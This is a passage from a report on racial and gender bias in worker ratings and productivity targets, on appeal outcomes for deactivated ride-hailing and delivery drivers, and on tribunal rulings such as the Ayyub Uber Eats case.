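Another possibility is that customers penalise people who don't fit the stereotype of the job. In *Expectation vs. reality*, Tran Nhat and Teubner (2025) had 198 people rate a man or a woman who had built an online shop selling either car parts or clothes. Neither gender nor the match between gender and product affected ratings overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who strongly associated men with cars and women with fashion were more lenient when a worker who fitted the stereotype disappointed them. The sample was too small to settle the main question, since the researchers would have needed 812 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect on expectations as small as the one they observed.

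Some studies find ratings that favour women. Tran Nhat and Teubner cite research on Fiverr in which women had substantially higher ratings than men in several male-dominated fields, including databases and financial consulting, with the opposite pattern in other fields. They also cite a field experiment on a mathematics forum, where women's posts at first got worse evaluations than men's. Once users could see a record of good answers, they favoured women over men with equivalent records. The researchers who ran the experiment think users had expected less of women and were therefore more impressed by the same record.

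These studies differ enough that a single fixed gender penalty is unlikely. Which gender is penalized seems to depend on the job, the worker's record and how well the work went. A platform can't assume that a result from ride-hailing applies to web design, and it may find no gap on average even though women are penalized in one category and men in another.

### Equal targets and unequal conditions

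A count of scanned items can disadvantage a group whose members need more breaks or get harder work, even though it involves no rater who could be biased.

A pregnant worker with a target of 175 items an hour might scan 180 an hour whenever she is at her station and still miss the target. If she makes three extra eight-minute trips to the toilet in a ten-hour shift and her employer divides her total by all ten hours, her rate is 172.8. A colleague who works at the same speed but takes two ten-minute prayer breaks would have a rate of 174. Deducting these breaks from the hours would put both rates back at 180. This wouldn't help someone whose disability slows the scanning itself, who would need a lower target or different work.

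Workers and officials have accused Amazon of this kind of unfairness. In 2019, three Muslim women of Somali origin who had worked at a Minnesota warehouse complained to the federal equal employment agency that pressure to meet their rates made them afraid to take time to pray. Amazon had said the previous year that short prayer breaks were paid, and that it adjusted productivity expectations for longer, unpaid ones. In October 2025, New Jersey's attorney general sued the company over its treatment of pregnant and disabled warehouse workers, alleging among other things that it had fired workers for missing productivity targets after they asked for adjustments. Amazon denied the allegations and said it approved more than 99% of requests related to pregnancy, but an approval rate doesn't show whether workers' targets changed. These disputes illustrate how a uniform pace can cause harm, though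 they don't establish how often this happens.

The results for age are less clear, because they depend on what the employer counts. Börsch-Supan and Weiss (2016), in *Productivity and Age*, used error records from a German vehicle assembly line and found no decline in productivity up to at least age 60. Older workers made slightly more errors but very few serious ones, so a score that counts every error equally would place them lower than one that weights errors by severity. The study can't show how older workers would rank in a warehouse that scores speed, because the assembly line set the same pace for everyone.

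Groups can also score differently because they are assigned work of unequal value. Madden (2012), in *Performance-Support Bias and the Gender Pay Gap among Stockbrokers*, studied two large American firms that paid brokers by a fixed formula based on sales. Women earned less because they sold less, but the firms had also given them less valuable accounts. When women and men received accounts with similar sales histories, women sold as much as men. The formula was accurate and treated every sale alike, but women appeared to perform worse because managers had allocated accounts unequally. Assigning shifts, delivery routes or warehouse aisles unequally can have the same effect.

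A formula can produce a pay gap between men and women even when no manager allocates the work. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, found that men driving for Uber in the United States earned about 7% more per hour than women, although neither the pay formula nor the matching of drivers to riders took account of gender. The researchers, who included an Uber economist, could explain the gap by where men drove, their greater experience on the app and their faster driving. This gap doesn't come from rater bias, but people can still disagree about whether a platform should reward faster driving.

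Ranking different kinds of work together creates a further problem. Suppose 100 people handle heavy goods at an average of 90 items an hour, and 100 handle light goods at an average of 110, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the employer ranks all 200 together, practically all of the slowest ten will be heavy-goods workers. If migrants fill 70 of the heavy jobs and 30 of the light ones, about seven of the ten will be migrants, although they make up half the workforce and are just as able as the others. Ranking the two jobs separately would reduce the expected number to five, but it would not explain why migrants got most of the heavy work.

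### Are measured scores fairer than managers?

Employers often argue that counting output keeps managers' prejudices out of the scores. If managers were the main source of unfair differences between groups, the gaps should be larger in managers' ratings than in objective measures such as output, errors or attendance.

Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic Group Differences in Measures of Job Performance*, combined American studies and found that the gaps between Black and white workers in objective measures were very similar to those in supervisors' ratings, or somewhat larger. This was true for quality of work, quantity of work and absence. An earlier meta-analysis by Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986) also found gaps of about the same size in the two kinds of measure.

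This is evidence against the claim that switching to objective measures will generally shrink the gaps, but it doesn't show that either kind of score is fair. Supervisors may have rated accurately, or may have been biased against Black workers on some qualities and lenient toward them on others. The objective figures may reflect worse equipment, shifts or training. A meta-analysis can't control for differences in the work if the studies it combines didn't. These studies also predate the software that now scores workers, some of which introduces its own errors, such as misrecognizing speech in certain accents.

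The gender gap in ratings depends on what managers are asked to judge. In a meta-analysis, Roth, Purvis and Bobko (2012) found that supervisors rated women's performance slightly higher than men's but thought men had more potential for promotion. Potential is a prediction, so managers can't check it against output when they judge it. Automating performance scores might not affect the judgement that was holding women back if promotion still depended on managers' impressions.

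The coding interviews give employers better support, because automatic tests showed a smaller gap between groups than interviewers' ratings of the same code did. But such tests suit work that a person does alone and that has a correct answer.

Managers can also influence output that they don't rate. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain who worked under different managers on different days, on nearly random schedules. They gave the managers an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to look for unconscious bias. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers scanned items more slowly, took longer between customers and were absent more often. Other cashiers' work did not change in this way. The researchers think biased managers spent less time with minority cashiers, who then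 put in less effort.

Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, so a check of the scanner data would have found no problem. But under unbiased managers, minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers. Biased managers affected the work itself, which the scanner measured correctly.

### Comparing the remedies

Changing the scale is easy and doesn't require the platform to know anyone's race. The main drawback is noise. A thumbs up or down may reduce the bias against one group but make everyone's score depend more on luck. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) surveys problems such as fake reviews, not racial bias, but its central finding that fixing one kind of error often makes another worse applies here too.

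A platform could instead correct the scores statistically. Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers behind the ride-hailing experiment, recommends that companies check whether customers rate workers fairly and adjust the ratings if they don't. The simplest method is to add the estimated bias to the score of everyone in the affected group. If customers rate a group 0.05 stars too low and the platform adds 0.07, the error shrinks to 0.02 in the group's favour. If the true bias is only 0.03, the same correction increases the error to 0.04. A correction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the true bias. This leaves considerable room for overestimating the bias, but findings on gender differ even on its direction, and a correction in the wrong direction would increase the error.

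Platforms that show customers a list of workers can also reserve places on it for highly rated workers from a group that customers underrate. Smit and Santos (2026) model this mathematically in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*. In their model, the platform chooses how many highly rated workers to list and how many of them must belong to the underrated group. Workers decide whether careful work is worth the effort, and customers report some of the underrated group's careful work as bad.

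Such bias can change workers' behaviour as well as their scores. Suppose a job pays $50, careful work costs the worker $18 in time and materials, and a good rating brings ten jobs a week compared with six for a bad one. A worker with fair ratings makes $320 a week by being careful (10 × $32) and $300 by being careless (6 × $50). If customers wrongly report a quarter of a worker's careful jobs as bad, careful work brings an average of nine jobs and $288 a week, less than the $300 from careless work. Biased ratings could therefore create a real difference in quality between groups, and later researchers might mistake that difference for the original cause of the lower ratings.

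In the model, promoting highly rated workers helps customers but reduces demand for the underrated group. Reserving some places on the list for well-rated members of that group makes the outcome much fairer and leaves customers only slightly worse off. It still helps when the platform has only a rough idea of the bias. The model simplifies a lot, since each worker is rated either good or bad and the latest rating replaces all earlier ones. It also doesn't apply to warehouses, where customers don't choose the worker.

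Auditors look for gaps between groups without changing any scores. DeCelles recommends that platforms run audits regularly, and Brookings proposes requiring them every year. Detecting a small gap takes many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, an auditor needs roughly 1,600 independent ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.07 stars. A large platform collects that many in minutes, but a single restaurant may take months, and several ratings of the same server provide less information than the same number of ratings of different servers. Auditors also need information about each worker's race or gender. The restaurant researchers had to infer both from names, which misclassifies some people and tends to make gaps look smaller.

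If scores differ between groups, an auditor still has to ask whether the work was equal. To help answer this, the auditor can compare workers on the same kind of job, in the same area and at the same time of day, then check the results against evidence that doesn't depend on customers' opinions, such as how often a repair needed a second visit. The auditor should also examine who got which jobs, because adjusting for job type would hide an unfair allocation.

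Employers could also stop using customer ratings for discipline. A prejudiced customer could then no longer get someone fired through a low rating, and employers would not need to know the size of the bias. DeCelles suggests a partial version, in which customers can leave detailed comments that don't affect pay. Removing ratings from discipline works best where the employer assigns the work, because on a site where customers choose whom to hire, a biased rating can still lose the worker business as long as customers can see it. The employer would also need another way to learn about bad service, probably complaints, and customers who rate minority workers more harshly may also be quicker to complain about them.

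## Appeal records: how often workers win

Even a rating system with no bias against any group will sometimes cause a worker to lose an account by mistake. Most public evidence on how often workers get such decisions reversed comes from ride-hailing and delivery platforms in the United States, where reported success rates range from about 2% to 100%. Much of that variation arises because the sources counted different groups of workers.

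### Who decides an appeal

Platform workers usually begin an appeal with a request in the app. In November 2023 Uber emailed Steve McDougall, who delivered meals by e-bike in Massachusetts, that it had closed his account for "fraudulent activity". The email gave no details, so in his appeal he could write only that he worked six days a week and had done nothing wrong. Uber rejected the appeal three months later, according to The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025). Uber says it concludes 99% of appeals within three days and that people review all of them. Kumar and Narayanan describe how workers in India receive one-line notices with no evidence, and must appeal through forms that are hidden several taps deep and have unclear deadlines.

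Khafagy reports in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (2025) that at Lyft, a member of the safety team who did not make the first decision reviews the evidence and decides the appeal. Drivers can send documents or ask for a phone call, but they rarely learn who complained or exactly when the incident happened. One Lyft driver in Philadelphia heard only that a customer had accused her of using her phone at the wheel. She had given more than 2,500 rides and didn't know which one the complaint was about.

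The companies withhold these details to protect passengers. Lyft argues that making complainants testify could force crime victims to relive the crime, according to Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*. In June 2025 Uber began showing drivers a short notice when a rider complains, along with a form for their side of the story. The notice gives the date and the type of behaviour. Drivers can respond while they still remember the trip fairly well, and before the complaints add up to a deactivation.

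Some appeals go to a panel that includes other workers, as at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse. In New York, Uber runs a review panel that it developed with the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation that Uber partly funds. The guild says many of the drivers it helps are back at work within a week. The panel doesn't hear cases in which a rider has accused the driver of a crime such as theft or assault.

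Ride-hailing drivers in Washington State can get help from a union-run driver centre. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100* (2023) requires a company that deactivates a driver to tell them the reason, the policy it says they broke, how long the deactivation will last and how to fix the problem. Uber drivers can appeal once they have lost access for three days, and the two sides then have 30 days to settle the case informally, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*.

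If they can't settle, the case goes to a form of arbitration, in which a panel that includes a neutral third party accepted by both sides makes a binding decision. The company must show just cause, meaning a good enough reason for the deactivation, and the panel can award back pay. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a back pay formula based on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. A driver who earned $8,400 in that time averaged $100 a day, so 111 days without access would be worth $11,100 before interest.

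Union staff used to copy a driver's earnings from screenshots into spreadsheets, and each report took two to three hours. Rao and colleagues built software that imports the data and produces the report in about two minutes. The software also let the union's lawyers check the company's figures against the driver's own records.

Some workers can also turn to a public body. In Australia, an independent tribunal can hear some deactivation cases, but only after the worker has lost access, and a formal hearing usually takes longer than an in-app review. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards takes complaints from delivery workers and others who find jobs through apps, but not from ride-hailing drivers. It can check whether the company followed the right procedure, but it can't examine the reason for a deactivation until June 2027, according to its *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights*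 (2025).

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards opened an online complaints portal in 2025, and more than 30 workers got their accounts back immediately, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. That suggests some deactivations were easy to correct once an official asked about them, but the review doesn't include the number of complaints. Public bodies can also act for many workers at once. In January 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2026) announced that its action against Uber would give up to 10,000 wrongfully deactivated delivery workers a chance to return.

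Amazon employees can keep working while they appeal a warning, but platform workers have usually lost access before they appeal. Seattle requires platforms to give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker, except for "egregious misconduct", which is the reason for most of the deactivations its labour office hears about. Many workers fall back on a second app. McDougall's weekly income dropped from about $900 to $500 in a good week when he had only DoorDash. A man in Louisiana lost his DoorDash account after failing a face scan, possibly because his hair and beard had grown. DoorDash took three months to reinstate him, and his weekly earnings fell from about $350 to $225.

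### The dispute over Proposition 22

Drivers in California are asking a court to decide whether Uber offers a real appeals process. Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, lets ride and delivery companies treat drivers as independent contractors on certain conditions. Courthouse News Service's *Drivers say Uber is not complying with California’s Proposition 22* explains that one condition is an appeals process for drivers who lose their accounts.

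On 20 April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United, which says it represents about 20,000 drivers, sued Uber in San Francisco. The group alleges that Uber has no "bona fide" appeals process and must therefore treat its drivers as employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Bypasses California Employee Carve-Out Law, Suit Says* (2026). An Uber spokesperson called the lawsuit a "stunt", as Wallace reports in *USA* (2026).

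Uber accepts appeals and sometimes grants them, so the case may depend on what a company must offer for its procedure to count as an appeals process. McDougall, in Massachusetts, submitted an objection and eventually got an answer, but he never learned what he was accused of doing. A court could reasonably find that a driver in his position had no real chance to respond.

The drivers want employee status because a smaller remedy might not change much. CalMatters (2026) found that no California state agency is responsible for enforcing Proposition 22, so drivers have to go to court themselves. Losing the right to use contractors would cost Uber far more than improving its appeals process.

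### Two counts in New York

In October 2025 the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF), a civil rights group, published an analysis of 341 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had collected from deactivated drivers. Of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The Independent Drivers Guild responded that it had got more than 4,000 New York drivers reinstated in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened. It also claimed to have won every case that went to arbitration.

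Both figures could be accurate. The survey looked for deactivated drivers, and somebody who got an account back within a week had little reason to take part. But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If 90% of all appeals succeeded, drivers who were still locked out would have to be 171 times as likely to answer as drivers who had returned:

(171 × 10) / (171 × 10 + 1 × 90) = 95%.

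That is possible for a survey by an organisation campaigning against deactivations. Drivers who lose their appeals also accumulate over the years. According to Quartz (2026), Uber told a court in 2026 that more than 12,000 drivers it had removed in New York since July 2019 could ask to return under a new city law. A survey that draws on such drivers will find mostly failed appeals, even if most appeals in a typical year succeed.

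The two counts probably also cover different kinds of cases. The guild says companies often "permanently" deactivate drivers for a late vehicle inspection or missing paperwork, then reinstate them once the drivers fix the problem. It finds false accusations by riders harder to deal with. Suppose the guild opened 4,440 cases, of which 3,900 were about paperwork and all succeeded. The guild could lose 440 of the other 540 and still win 90% overall. A driver falsely accused of harassment would then have less than a one in five chance of winning.

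Uber could not confirm the guild's total of 4,000 reinstatements and pointed out that the guild submits cases that are more than a year old. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. Wishnia estimates that this would be about 1,500 people, or around 3,000 a year. The guild's total could still be correct if it includes older cases, Lyft drivers or suspensions that Uber doesn't call permanent.

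A rate of just under 2% in six months also adds up over time for drivers who depend on the work. If the rate stayed the same and every driver faced the same risk, about 18% would lose their accounts at some point in five years. More than four-fifths of the drivers in the survey had worked for the apps for more than five years.

The guild calls the alliance an association of taxi owners and suggested that "some kind of fraud" had affected the alliance's survey. Lyft said the survey "isn't grounded in reality". The alliance calls the guild a company union because of its funding from Uber. In Documented's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Fight Back Against Accounts Being Randomly Deactivated* (2023), drivers said they had asked the guild for help and it had done nothing.

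Both organisations had a stake in the numbers. The alliance wanted the city to ban deactivations without good cause, while the guild thought such a law would undermine the process it had developed with Uber. The city passed the law in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it in July, a week before it was due to take effect, as Wiessner reports in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (2026).

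The survey is good evidence that many long-serving drivers have appealed and lost. The guild's figure suggests that drivers with a fixable problem have a good chance if someone helps them. Neither shows how likely the average appeal is to succeed. Estimating that would require a random sample of everyone who appealed.

### Chicago's 3.5%

City records in Chicago don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but they count all deactivated drivers, including those who never appealed. Between January 2019 and July 2026, ride-hailing companies deactivated more than 30,000 drivers there and reinstated about 3.5% of them, according to POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). Drivers who didn't appeal may have found other work or known that the company was right. If one in ten drivers appealed, the success rate would be about 35%, and if one in twenty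 did, it would be about 70%.

The low figure does show that few Chicago drivers return by any route. Gregory Hardin was one of those who had not. He said he had high ratings when Uber flagged his account after he logged in from a new phone. He wrote a long appeal and then emailed repeatedly, but Uber did not change its decision.

### Seattle's driver centre

The most useful data come from a driver centre that a union ran in Seattle from July 2021 to January 2023, before the statewide system replaced it. In *Deactivation with and without Representation*, Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) analysed about 1,400 of its cases, using case records rather than drivers' memories or a campaign group's total.

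About 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) gives a median suspension of 111 days for these drivers, while the Star gives 11 weeks (77 days). The median leaves out the fifth of drivers who never returned, so only about 40% of all the drivers the centre helped were back within 111 days.

This delay and Uber's claim that it concludes 99% of appeals within three days may both be accurate. Uber's figure was for a later period, after it had hired more reviewers, and a rejection also concludes an appeal. If Uber rejected a driver's appeal on the second day and the union got the decision reversed four months later, Uber could record two days and the centre about 120. Drivers whose problems Uber solved quickly would also have had no reason to go to the centre.

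Lyft criticised the study for this reason, saying it ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. This is a fair objection to using 80% as the success rate for all appeals, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The centre would have missed easy cases that the companies resolved themselves, which would lower its success rate, and drivers who knew they had no case, which would raise it.

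Over half of the cases were about what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned document in place of an original. Another 44% concerned safety, including passengers' complaints and reports of reckless driving. About three-quarters of drivers in the safety cases got their accounts back. Since the overall rate was 80%, about 84% of drivers in the other cases must have succeeded. Seattle drivers facing safety complaints therefore did almost as well as those with paperwork problems, so the guild's difficulty with accusations in New York may not be inevitable.

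One of the Seattle drivers, Anwar Abdella, said two drunk passengers attacked him after he stopped to let one of them be sick. The police decided he was not at fault, but Uber had already closed his account and, he said, did not answer him. Uber responded after the centre took up his case, and it reactivated his account about 11 months after the incident.

Drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. Schwartz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companies more often deactivated drivers of colour for problems that could be resolved. If 100 drivers in each group lost their accounts, and 85 drivers of colour and 70 white drivers got them back, more white drivers would lose their accounts for good, but more drivers of colour would go months without income over something that did not justify removing them.

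That pattern is consistent with bias, but there are other possible explanations. Immigrant drivers may have had more problems with documents written in English, which the centre could easily fix. White drivers may have resolved simple problems directly with the company and brought only harder cases to the centre. In focus groups, many of the 16 drivers described complaints that were invented, retaliatory or racist, but the sample is too small to show how much such complaints contributed to the difference.

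### Appeals over low ratings

Very little of this evidence is about low scores. Uber attributed its permanent deactivations in New York largely to fraud and safety incidents. Among drivers surveyed there, 74% of those deactivated by Uber and 85% of those deactivated by Lyft had ratings of at least 4.8 at the time. In Chicago, alleged false information or documents accounted for just under 20% of deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% in early 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026). The city's data don't distinguish real forgeries from mistakes.

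None of these sources gives a success rate for appeals over low ratings, and the rates for other appeals are a poor guide because those workers have to prove something different. A driver with an expired inspection can send in a new certificate. One accused of dangerous driving may have dashcam footage of the trip. But a driver whose average has fallen to 4.4 has to show that some of 500 anonymous ratings shouldn't count. If the platform calculated the average correctly and every rating was sincere, a reviewer may have no factual error to correct, even if the threshold is unreasonable.

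Appeals over low ratings are therefore likely to succeed less often, unless the reviewer can consider whether the rule is fair. Seattle's law bars companies from deactivating delivery workers for their average rating alone, so a worker could win without disputing any individual rating. However, the labour office can't yet investigate whether such a rule is fair.

The two kinds of appeal overlap when a customer lies. Uber acknowledges that some people make false accusations to get a refund, and says it no longer counts allegations from customers it has caught doing this in ratings or deactivation decisions. An appeal that exposes such a customer could in principle also correct other drivers' scores.

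### What a reversal proves

The Seattle figure doesn't show that 80% of deactivations were mistakes, though Rao and colleagues cite it as evidence that deactivations are largely arbitrary. Suppose a platform deactivates 5,000 drivers, 1,000 of them ask a driver centre for help, and 800 are reinstated. If 500 of the 800 had let a document expire and then renewed it, the platform was right both to suspend them and to reinstate them. The other 300 were deactivated by mistake. They make up 30% of the drivers who asked for help, but mistakes could account for as little as 6% of all deactivations if every driver who didn't ask for help was correctly deactivated.

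A company may also reverse a decision because defending it would cost more, especially once the driver has a union lawyer. Some reversals depend on evidence that did not exist when the company made the decision, such as a police report. In those cases, the original decision may have been reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong.

A low reversal rate doesn't prove that the decisions were right either. Uber rejected McDougall's appeal, then reviewed his case again and decided that he could return. A count of ordinary appeals alone would have recorded the original decision as correct. Uber also reviewed the case of Peter Calnan again and let him return. Calnan, a retired police officer, had received an identically worded email. Both had often delivered to the same woman, who ordered coffee several times a day, and McDougall suspected that Uber's software had mistaken this for a scheme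 to earn bonuses. Several Chicago drivers got their accounts back only after going to a television station, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026).

High reversal rates can also result from deliberate caution. If a platform suspends every driver who has at least a one in four chance of having assaulted a passenger, up to three-quarters of the people it suspends may be innocent. A careful review would reinstate most of them, and the platform could still defend the suspensions as a precaution. That defence is much weaker if the review takes 111 days, and it hardly applies to suspensions for an expired document or a low rating.

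Back pay would let a platform keep taking such precautions but make it bear the cost of suspending an innocent driver. Washington's system offers back pay but excludes deactivations related to an allegation of assault or harassment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Drivers suspended as a precaution after such an allegation therefore can't use it to recover lost income.

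## Tribunal and court decisions: what a fair review requires

A platform's own reviewers usually ask whether a worker broke its rules. Courts and tribunals can also ask whether the rules and the review were fair, so a worker can win without showing that the company miscalculated the score. The main decisions so far come from Australia, the United States and Europe. They rest on different laws, and several concern only one worker or one employer.

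### The 85% rule at Uber Eats

Umair Ayyub started working through Uber's apps in September 2018. He drove passengers on more than 18,000 trips, then switched to Uber Eats in Canberra and made over 5,800 deliveries without a recorded complaint about a defective order. On 8 July 2025 Uber Eats deactivated him because too many of his ratings were negative. On 10 April 2026 a Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission, a three-member panel of Australia's workplace tribunal, ruled that the deactivation was unfair, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*.

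Customers and merchants rated couriers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Uber Eats required at least 85% of ratings to be positive. It introduced this threshold in late 2024 but did not tell Ayyub about it until 21 February 2025. Only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating, so a courier would have to make about 140 deliveries to collect ten ratings.

The few customers who leave ratings may not be typical. Suppose a courier makes 1,000 deliveries and 980 customers are satisfied. If 58 of the satisfied customers and 14 of the 20 dissatisfied ones leave a rating, 81% of the ratings are positive. The courier fails the 85% rule even though 98% of customers were satisfied. Nobody can tell whether this happened to Ayyub, because most of Ayyub's customers left no rating.

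Twenty of Ayyub's last 100 ratings before his preliminary deactivation notice were negative, and nine of those had no explanation. In another negative rating, a merchant complained that he had no delivery bag. Ayyub testified that he always used one, and Uber did not challenge this. Without the nine unexplained ratings, he would have had 80 positive ratings out of 91, or 88%. Some of the nine may have been deserved, but neither Ayyub nor a reviewer could find out why they were given.

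Uber also applied the threshold in two ways without telling couriers. It kept a running total from the date it first notified a courier about low ratings, and it separately required 85% across the last ten rated trips. After his final warning, Ayyub's ratings were 85.7% positive, but the earlier ones kept his running total below the threshold. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

| | Positive ratings | All ratings | Share positive |
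|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final warning | 32 | 40 | 80.0% |
| After the final warning | 12 | 14 | 85.7% |
| Running total | 44 | 54 | 81.5% |

A final warning is of little use to a worker if complying with it can't save the job. If this courier's ratings after the warning stayed at 85.7% positive, it would take 280 of them to raise the running percentage to 85%. With 7.2% of deliveries rated, that is about 3,900 deliveries. Even if every rating were positive, it would take 14, or nearly 200 deliveries.

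The ten-trip test is also stricter than it looks. With ten ratings, a courier can score 80% or 90% but not 85%, so the rule allows only one thumbs down. If ratings are independent, a courier who gets 90% positive ratings in the long run would fail the test about 26% of the time.

### Why the deactivation was unfair

The Full Bench found that Uber had applied the threshold unreasonably, because it judged Ayyub partly on ratings from before he knew about the standard and used a method it never disclosed. A company could still use an 85% threshold and avoid this objection if it announced the figure and the method in advance and counted only later ratings.

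The bench also objected to the review. Software made every decision up to the preliminary deactivation notice, with no human involved. A team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply, but could consider only five prescribed matters. He had explained that parking in Canberra was difficult, that traffic held him up and that deliveries to apartment buildings took longer. None of these explanations fell within the five matters, so the reviewers had to ignore them.

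Australian platforms must follow the *Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code* (2024) when they remove a worker. In a case involving Uber, the bench held that the code requires the platform to weigh up the factors that matter in the case, and that a person has to do the weighing. The bench called Uber's approach "illogical and arbitrary" (Ittimani, 2026, *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers*).

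The problem was the reviewers' instructions more than their diligence. If 100 couriers reply to a notice and 30 have a good excuse that isn't on the list, the reviewers will reject all 30, however carefully they read. Better training or more time would not change this unless Uber also let reviewers accept other excuses.

Uber made two further mistakes. Its warnings told Ayyub that he could get support from "a person", but did not mention, as the code requires, that this could be a union delegate or employee. Uber decided on 3 June to deactivate him but waited 35 days to send the final notice. The code requires a platform to notify the worker as soon as reasonably practicable, and Uber's system had acted quickly at every earlier stage.

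The Commission ordered Uber to reactivate Ayyub. It also found that he should receive lost pay and told the two sides to discuss the amount.

### Why other couriers lost

Kumar, an Uber courier, lost his account in April 2025 with a rating of 81%, below the 85% threshold that the Fair Work Commission had found reasonable in two earlier cases. He had averaged 75% after a first deactivation warning and 70% over ten ratings after a second. On 5 August 2025, the Commission found that Uber had followed the code and that a human representative had considered his reply (*FWC Bulletin*, 2025).

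That decision depended partly on how much the tribunal should defer to the company. Under Australia's ordinary unfair dismissal law, the Commission has to decide for itself whether an employee probably did what the employer alleges. In Kumar's case, it held that the code requires only that the platform had reasonable grounds for believing it had a valid reason. Uber could meet that test by producing its guidelines, its evidence on how the rating system worked and Kumar's score.

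Waqar Ahmad Dar, a courier in Launceston, also lost. His ratings were between 64% and 76% over several months, and he admitted he sometimes failed to deliver orders to the right place, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Launceston Uber Eats driver with low ratings loses bid to be reinstated*.

Ayyub lost at first, before a single member of the Commission in January 2026. On appeal, the Transport Workers' Union supported him and a lawyer argued his case, whereas the couriers in the two earlier cases had represented themselves. HCAMag reports that this allowed the Full Bench to examine questions that nobody had raised before.

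Representation probably matters a great deal in a dispute about a score. A courier can't object to a running total that the company has never mentioned. Even if the company describes the method in its evidence, somebody has to notice that good ratings after a warning hardly affect the result, and a courier who argues only that customers were unfair does not challenge the method.

But the facts were different too. Kumar's ratings got worse after his warning, so he didn't lose his account because of an undisclosed running total, and Dar had admitted to real mistakes. Either might have lost even with a lawyer. They could still have challenged the list of permitted excuses, if Uber's reviewers used the same list.

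Uber Eats had used an 85% rating threshold before the version that Ayyub challenged. SBS's *Uber Eats driver fights back over sacking for poor rating* describes how Amita Gupta, in Adelaide, lost her account years earlier after she was allegedly ten minutes late with a delivery and her rating fell below 85%. Coleman Greig Lawyers' *Fair Work Commission rules Uber Eats drivers are not employees* reports that her unfair dismissal claim failed because she was not an employee. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether the threshold was fair. In 2024, Parliament extended protection against unfair deactivation to workers like her.

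No court appears to have overturned the Ayyub decision by early December 2026. On 30 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reported the court's finding that the driver's AI-assisted arguments did not reveal a jurisdictional error, a mistake about the limits of a tribunal's legal powers. The dismissal of that driver's challenge doesn't weaken the Ayyub decision, which went against the company.

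### Whether a person really made the decision

Courts in the Netherlands had already considered what counts as human involvement. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, arguing that it had deactivated them for alleged fraud through such decisions. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's reply that members of its risk team had examined the cases.

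On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew about the cases, what qualified them to judge or how they had weighed the evidence, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating them. Uber continued to maintain that people had made the decisions. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give drivers the explanation the appeal court had required.

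The Court of Appeal expected Uber to show that the review was real. Drivers can't know what happened inside the risk team, so they would find it almost impossible to prove that a review was superficial. A company can easily show that a review was real if it records what each reviewer read and why they rejected the worker's explanation, but it can't do so if it records only the click of an "approve" button.

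Amazon had a similar problem in Australia. The Fair Work Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025) describes the deactivation of a driver for Amazon Flex, which pays people to deliver parcels in their own vehicles. Bandameeda had made about 22,000 deliveries, and the app gave him its highest standing, "Fantastic". In April 2025 a customer complained that he had entered the house to leave an envelope. Bandameeda said the front door was open and a man inside had told him to come in.

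Amazon emailed him at 11:46 one morning and gave him 48 hours to respond or ask for a discussion. He answered in under two hours, with phone numbers for his wife and a friend. He later explained that he found it hard to write in English and wanted Amazon to call them. Nobody called, and Amazon sent the final notice at 8:56 the next morning, about 21 hours after its first email.

Amazon argued that Bandameeda had never asked for a discussion. The commissioner held that his email was a request for one, because he was clearly trying to give more information and have the case reviewed. Amazon's only witness was a lawyer who knew about crucial parts of the review second-hand, which the commissioner said left "important gaps" in the company's case. The commissioner ordered Amazon to reactivate Bandameeda and pay his lost earnings.

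A high score did not protect Bandameeda from a hasty decision. His case also shows why a written form can be a poor way to hear a worker's side. A worker with a good explanation may still write a confusing email. A phone call might have settled within minutes whether a man in the house had invited Bandameeda in.

### Telling workers what they are accused of

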